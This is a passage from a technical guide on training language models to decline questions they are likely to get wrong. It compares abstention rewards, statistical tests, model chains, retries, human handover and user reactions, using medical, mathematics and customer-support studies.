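The training worked as intended, since the answers became more reliable as the penalty rose and each model's conditional accuracy exceeded its threshold. But the model trained at λ = 5 answered only 7 in 100 MedMCQA questions. At the support desk's λ of 4, it would earn about 2.5 points per 100 questions, and at the law office's λ of 6.9, it would score just below 0. The starting model had too little medical knowledge for abstention training to make it useful.

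The penalty stated in the prompt can't explain these changes. Before penalty training, the model abstained on 6.6% of MedMCQA questions when the stated penalty was 1 and on 5.9% when it was 5.

To see whether the models declined the right questions, the researchers checked how well the model trained at λ = 0 answered the questions that the λ = 1 model usually declined. On MATH, it solved 33.6% of them, compared with 88.5% of all problems. On MedMCQA, it answered 37.6% of them correctly, compared with 50.1% of all questions. Abstention was better than random on both datasets, but much less selective on the medical questions.

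Mohamadi and colleagues consider the near-total abstention at λ = 10 reasonable, because the threshold of 90.9% is higher than the conditional accuracy of any of their medical models. However, their figures suggest that the model abstained slightly too often. The λ = 5 model usually answered 225 of the MedMCQA questions, and the published averages imply that the λ = 0 model got between 92% and 95% of those right. Answering them would have earned a positive score even at λ = 10.

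Coverage didn't carry over well between the two exams. The λ = 1 model answered 54% of MedMCQA questions but 76% of MedQA questions, although the λ = 0 model was about equally accurate on both. The MedQA result at λ = 5 is uncertain because the model answered only about 71 questions. A rough 95% interval for its conditional accuracy runs from 76% to 92%, so the true value could be below the 83.3% threshold.

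### Granite and Qwen at four abstention rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward r for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Answering is better than abstaining when 2p − 1 is above r, or:

p > (1 + r) / 2

The equivalent error penalty is λ = (1 + r) / (1 − r). The researchers used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on about 8,000 questions:

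| Reward r | Threshold (equivalent λ) | Granite correct | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% (0.33) | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% (0.6) | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% (1) | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
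| 0.3 | 65% (1.86) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

For Qwen, only the highest reward clearly helped. At r = 0.3, the trained model gave 17.4 points fewer correct answers and 17.0 points fewer wrong ones than before training, so it is better when λ is above about 1. At r = 0, it gave almost 10 points fewer correct answers and about as many wrong ones as before.

The threshold helps explain Granite's results. When Granite had to answer every question, it got 46.8% right. At r = 0 the threshold is 50%, so answering everything gives an average reward of about −0.06 per question, while answering nothing gives 0. A model with this accuracy that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best by not answering. At r = 0.3 the threshold rises to 65%, and the advantage of not answering is larger. Qwen got 67.5% right when it had to answer every question, which is above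 both thresholds.

A model that could tell which of its answers were more reliable would still give them. Granite did this to some extent at r = 0, where about 71% of its few answers were right, but not at r = 0.3. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering even questions that it got right about 95% of the time when forced to answer.

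Jha and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, replacing a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". At r = −0.25, Granite then abstained on 21% of MedMCQA questions, but only 49% of its answers were right, about the same as without this step. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training a model to abstain on randomly chosen questions teaches it to abstain at random.

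The researchers tried the random fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because Granite almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended MATH problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Without the fine-tuning, Granite ended with 66% correct, 34% wrong and no abstentions. With it and r = −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of problems, but only 57% of its answers were right.

### What 100 test questions can establish

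The test set had only about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of this size and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval (or a Bayesian one), which for a measured share F on n questions is:

( F + z²/2n ± z × √( F(1 − F)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

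Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 100, Qwen's results are:

| | Before training | Trained at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% (56–74%) | 48.0% (38–58%) |
| Wrong | 27.3% (20–37%) | 10.3% (6–18%) |
| Conditional accuracy | 71% (61–79%) | 82% (71–90%) |

Chance would not easily explain the drop in wrong answers. The λ at which the trained model becomes better is much less certain. If we treat the two results as separate samples, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.2. The highest λ at which the trained model's answers are worth giving could be anywhere from 2.4 to 9. A support desk with λ = 4 can't tell from this test whether to use the model.

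### One adjustable model instead of several

Training a model for each λ is inconvenient for a service with several classes of question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with the penalty stated in each prompt, drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. If the stated penalty doesn't affect a model's answers, training at random penalties amounts to training at their average.

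He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, got a single model to respond much more strongly. The prompt states the answer threshold p instead of the penalty. They attribute an earlier failure to two causes. Standard GRPO hides the size of the penalty, and without its division by the standard deviation, a few examples with very large penalties can dominate training. Their method drops the division and scales the rewards:

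- Correct answer: (1 − p)^b
- Abstention: 0
- Wrong answer: −p × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

All the rewards at a given p shrink by the same factor, so the threshold stays at p. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training. At p = 0.9, this reduces the penalty for a wrong answer from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.1. Through the large early penalties, the model learns to distinguish the targets, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

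Across eight tests, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-4B's abstention from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the instruction but fell short of the requested 90% accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions it could rarely answer, it missed its targets by 38 points on average. The model was trained by He and colleagues on mathematics and general questions, and they report no separate results for medical ones. Their first explanation can't account for the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues saw, because that experiment had already dropped the division.

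A team can also train one model to give good answers, then withhold the answers that have low confidence scores. The evidence on this is mixed. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained to state its confidence in words. At λ = 1, the expected scores differed by only 1.5 points per 100 problems. At λ = 10, the confidence method answered 42.7% of problems correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, while the model trained for that penalty answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% incorrectly.

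*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* used a probe on the model's activations instead of stated confidence, and compared methods on trivia at equal coverage. One model was trained only for accuracy, and the probe decided which of its answers to withhold. The error rate among its remaining answers was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The paper also found that TruthRL outperformed a good confidence score on the untrained model mainly because it gave better answers, not because it chose better when to abstain.

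Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, but similar changes in both medical studies changed it a lot. A team therefore can't assume that a new reward will produce the coverage it wants.

### Choosing the operating point

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Set λ for the service, with a plausible range around it.
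2. Measure the starting model's accuracy when it has to answer everything. If this is far below the answer threshold, training will probably remove most of the answers, and a stronger model or more domain knowledge should come first.
3. Train versions at three or more penalties, with at least one below λ and one above it. Each medical model took Mohamadi and colleagues 22 to 33 GPU-hours. Include a version trained only for accuracy, with a confidence score and several cut-offs.
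4. Run every version on the questions set aside for tuning, and plot the share of wrong answers against coverage. Discard any version that gives fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than another.
5. Calculate the expected score, T − λF, for the rest. A more cautious version is better if λ exceeds the number of correct answers it loses divided by the number of wrong answers it avoids.
6. Test the chosen version once on questions that played no part in the choice, and check that the lower end of the interval for conditional accuracy is above the threshold.

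Step 5 gives these results for the medical models:

| Best choice | λ on MedMCQA | λ on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | Below 0.65 | Below 0.66 |
| Trained at λ = 1 | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
| Trained at λ = 2 | 0.96 to 2.3 | 0.93 to 2.3 |
| Trained at λ = 5 | 2.3 to 6.7 | 2.3 to 6.0 |
| Abstain on everything | Above 6.7 | Above 6.0 |

The ranges are almost the same for the two exams, even though coverage differed a lot at λ = 1. So a ranking of versions may carry over to new questions better than an estimate of how many questions staff will have to handle.

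If two versions have nearly equal scores, the choice can depend on how many declined questions the staff can handle. If the best version changes within the plausible range of λ, a better estimate of λ is more useful than another training run.

### What exam questions leave out

A multiple-choice exam question includes the right answer among its options. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark built from real patient cases, cites evidence that models rely partly on cues in the options, since their scores drop when familiar options are changed or removed. A model that recognizes a drug's name in a list may not produce it when a nurse asks an open question, so its knowledge boundary may be narrower in practice than on the exam.

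Exam writers also supply the details needed to answer, while patients often don't know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but standard medical benchmarks had not predicted the failure. Neither training study tested whether a model would ask for a missing detail.

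*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that a clinician's questions often depend on one another. Exams score each question separately. If a case needs four decisions and a model gets each right 87% of the time, it gets all four right only 57% of the time, if its errors are independent. Abstaining at the second step may also leave the clinician with a half-finished plan, and neither reward accounts for that harm. Both studies also penalize every wrong option equally, although one may delay treatment by a day and another may be a fatal dose.

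Little research connects exam scores to clinical results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address how their scores relate to clinical performance. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites a review that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in actual clinical use. A clinic can use exam questions to compare training rewards, but it needs its own staff's questions, in their own words, to choose which version of the model to use.

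## What to do with a question the model declines

Whichever version a team chooses will decline some questions, and the people who asked them still need answers. The options differ in cost, and most of them can bring back the errors that the team trained the model to avoid:

| Next step | Cost | When it defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Computation and a short delay | The model guesses in the end |
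| Pass the question to another model | Another model call, and perhaps private data sent to another company | The other model knows no more and is just more willing to guess |
| Search for documents | A search and a longer prompt | The search finds only similar documents, and the model answers from them |
| Ask the user for what is missing | The user's time | The question is complete, and the model lacks the knowledge |
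| Hand the question to a person | Staff time and waiting | Staff can't keep up, or they approve the model's guess unchecked |

The best next step depends on why the model declined. For example, repeating the question won't help a model that doesn't know a fault code, and searching manuals won't reveal which machine the customer owns. If a search fails, the system must be able to decline again. MedTrust-RAG instead answers from memory after three failed rounds of searching.

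### Asking the same model again

In their logic-puzzle experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the prompt whenever the model trained at λ = 1 abstained, and accepted the first answer it gave. The model samples its words at random, so a new attempt may follow a different line of reasoning. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

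The remaining responses were wrong, so the error rate must have risen from about 3% to 7%. Of the 19 percentage points of extra answers, 15 were right and 4 were wrong, an accuracy of 79%. Such answers are worth giving only if λ is below 3.75, so the support desk with λ = 4 would do slightly better by letting the model abstain.

To see how the errors return, suppose that on each attempt at a question the model abstains with probability a and gives a wrong answer with probability w. If the attempts are independent, then after up to k of them:

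chance of a wrong answer = w × (1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a)

Suppose a model abstains from a question 90% of the time, answers wrongly 8% of the time and answers correctly 2% of the time. Repeating the question until the model answers, up to ten times, raises the chance of a wrong answer to 52% and of a right one to 13%. Wrong answers are still four times as likely as right ones, but retrying removes much of the protection that abstention gave the user.

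A team can test for this by recording which attempt produced each answer and grading the late answers separately. Retries should stop when the accuracy of the newly gained answers falls below the answer threshold. Overall conditional accuracy is a poor guide, since it fell only from 96% to 93% on the puzzles. The test also needs many late answers, because even with 100 of them and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points.

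Accepting a late answer only if two attempts agree would filter out scattered guesses, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Passing the question to another model

Mohamadi and colleagues also arranged five of their puzzle models in a chain, from the most cautious (λ = 10) to one that always answers (λ = 0). Each model passed a puzzle to the next only when it abstained. The chain got 88.1% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 queries, compared with about 84% for the always-answering model alone. But 11.5% of the chain's responses were wrong, whereas the most cautious model declined about a third of the puzzles and was wrong in less than 1% of its answers.

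They repeated the experiment on competition mathematics and reported the results for chains of each length. The last column follows from the differences between rows:

| Models in the chain, by training λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers added by the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 96% |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 88% |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 83% |
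| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 75% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 32% |

A chain should end before the accuracy of the added answers falls below the service's threshold. With these figures, the support desk would stop after the model trained at λ = 2, the law office (λ = 6.9) would stop after the model trained at λ = 5, and the clinic (λ = 16.5) would use only the first model. Almost nobody would want the last model, because two thirds of the answers it adds are wrong.

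The chain's advantage over a single model is also small. The model trained at λ = 2 got 85.8% right and 6.1% wrong by itself. Putting two more cautious models in front of it added about one point of correct answers but required 46% more queries. When compute is plentiful, another option is to sample the always-answering model 16 times and take the most common answer. This gave 91.1% correct and 8.9% wrong, which is more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the full chain.

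These chains have not been tried on medical questions, but results from the medical models suggest that a second model may also do poorly on the questions the first declines. On the 292 MedQA questions that the λ = 1 model usually declined, the always-answering model was right only 36% of the time. All the models in a chain started from the same base model, so the later ones added little knowledge. A larger model, or one trained in the field, may well do better. The team should measure its accuracy on the declined questions, since they are probably harder than average.

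### Asking the user for what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes the training of the small model that identifies what is missing when it abstains. *DeclineCraft* also tests this model. The unanswerable questions in *Abstain-R1* are clear in meaning but lack a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples with explanations, then used GRPO on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

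| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3, plus 0.7 if the explanation matches a reference |

On their test of about 2,900 questions, the results were:

| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with a correct explanation | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
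| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 60.1% | 70.8% | 15.0% |

The training worked, but the last row suggests trying a larger model with a few worked examples first. Only one of the five examples given to that model was an unanswerable question. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing, so the explanation scores partly measure how closely a model agrees with DeepSeek-V3.

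For a specialist service, the bigger problem is that the rewards encourage the model to guess when it should abstain. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores −1. Removing the penalty for abstaining isn't enough, because Liang and colleagues found that the model then declined 36.2% of the answerable questions. A team could combine their reward for explanations with a penalty for wrong answers, though Liang and colleagues did not test this. Their test also ends with the explanation, before any user supplies the missing detail.

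### Handing the question to a person

Handing declined questions to staff works if they can keep up. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to reduce the number of questions that need a person at a given error rate. The model states a confidence score with each answer, and training rewards it for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The method sorts a batch of sampled answers by confidence and gives the more confident ones more weight. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. An answer's weight is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong, so the penalty for an error is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident.

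After training on general questions, Qwen2.5-7B was tested on MedQA with a target accuracy of 75%, the threshold for λ = 3. It answered 3% of the 1,273 questions and got 78.9% of those right, apparently 30 out of 38. The 95% interval runs from 64% to 89%, so the test can't confirm that the model meets the target. People would have to answer the other 97%, so a hospital would save almost nothing. The models in this comparison got only 57–59% right when they answered everything, and better ranking can't make up for that much missing knowledge.

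The best evidence from a working service comes from customer support. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out steps in the operators' software, such as filling in a form or sending a message. One model proposes the next step, and a second, the *critic*, estimates whether it is correct. The system takes a consequential step only if the critic's score is high enough. Otherwise an operator takes over, and the system resumes from where the operator leaves off.

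The company introduced it gradually. The system first recorded operators at work, then proposed steps for them to accept or correct, and only then acted alone. Three randomized comparisons measured operators' active time per customer:

| Comparison | Customers per group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then selective automation | 15,500 | 227 s | 139 s | −39% |
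| Scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 125 s | 105 s | −16% |
| Automation with a person approving the final step, then without | 17,000 | 188 s | 150 s | −20% |

The paper gives the last change as 25%, but the times it reports work out to 20%. Blind ratings of how well the cases were resolved showed no significant difference in any comparison. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, but this figure includes sessions in which customers stopped replying, and some of them may have given up.

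Operators accepted 87% of the proposed clicks but only 51% of the proposed messages. Messages are the part of the work most like answering a specialist question, so the time savings may not carry over to a service that mainly gives written answers.

A team also has to decide whether reviewers should see the answer the model withheld. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance (2026)* tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. A withheld answer is more likely than usual to be wrong, so it seems safer for reviewers to form their own view before seeing it.

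### How users react to doubt and refusals

Users may press a service to abstain less, even when abstaining protects them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 general questions with prepared responses. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, and the other responses were split evenly between correct and false answers. Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones but more satisfying than refusals.

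When users received two refusals, giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, the increase was small and could have been due to chance. Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so occasional refusals may do little harm to a service's reputation, even if users dislike each one.

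Refusals could also make users trust the remaining answers too much. Nahar and colleagues found no sign of this, since participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused. But participants still rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy on average, so their trust was already too high.

People who consider themselves experts may react differently from others when a system withholds some advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of personal finance decisions, with advice on all or only some of them. Selective advice made self-perceived experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they had less to weigh against their own judgment, but it tended to make other participants less willing. The system withheld advice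 at random, and the advice it gave was always sound, so greater acceptance did no harm. In a clinic, the same effect could lead staff to accept occasional wrong answers too.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems (2025)*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, showing participants low AI confidence scores reduced their trust in the system and their agreement with it, and made them take longer. High scores slightly lowered their diagnostic performance, perhaps because they relied too much on a system that was right about 80% of the time. None of these experiments involved lawyers.

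### Reviewing answers after release

Experts need to review samples of both the answered and the declined questions. For the declined ones, the team can make the model answer, as it did before release, without showing users the result. If the withheld answers about one product are right more often than the threshold requires, the system is too cautious about that product. Staff replies to questions the model handed over can serve as reference answers once someone has checked them.

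Answers just above the confidence cut-off are worth checking at a higher rate, but the team then has to weight each group by its size when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose 10% of answers are near the cut-off and 12% of those are wrong, while 2% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%. A reviewer who checked equal numbers from each group and ignored the groups' sizes would report 7%.

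Routine corrections by staff are a less reliable measure. Borovkov and colleagues analyzed 9,370 rejected suggestions and found that 37.2% were rejected because of operators' preferences or optional steps. Reviewers should therefore mark factual errors separately from wording they would have changed.

The same company trains and monitors its system separately for each type of request. If one type crosses a warning limit, the system stops acting alone on those requests and goes back to proposing steps. Operators' corrections provide new training data, and the company resets the critic's cut-off before restoring automation. Rare types of request stay under human control until there are enough examples. A clinic could treat children's doses or a newly approved drug in the same way.

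Some changes call for new estimates of the boundary before any errors appear:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Boundary labels, cut-offs and the full test |
| New or revised documents | Searches and answers for the affected questions, then their cut-offs |
| New guideline or court ruling | Reference answers first, then the affected questions |
| New product or type of user | A fresh sample of real questions, with staff answering in the meantime |

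After a guideline changes, a grader using an old answer key would mark the new correct answer wrong and the outdated one right. Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a model update. If 40 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and 45 go from wrong to right, accuracy rises by half a point, but the system may be confidently wrong on 40 questions it used to answer reliably. The team should therefore compare the two versions question by question.

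If the system uses a confidence cut-off to decide when to abstain, the team can often adjust the cut-off in a day. A model that learned in training to decline questions about a product may keep declining them after the product's manual becomes available, so the team has to relabel those questions and train the model again.
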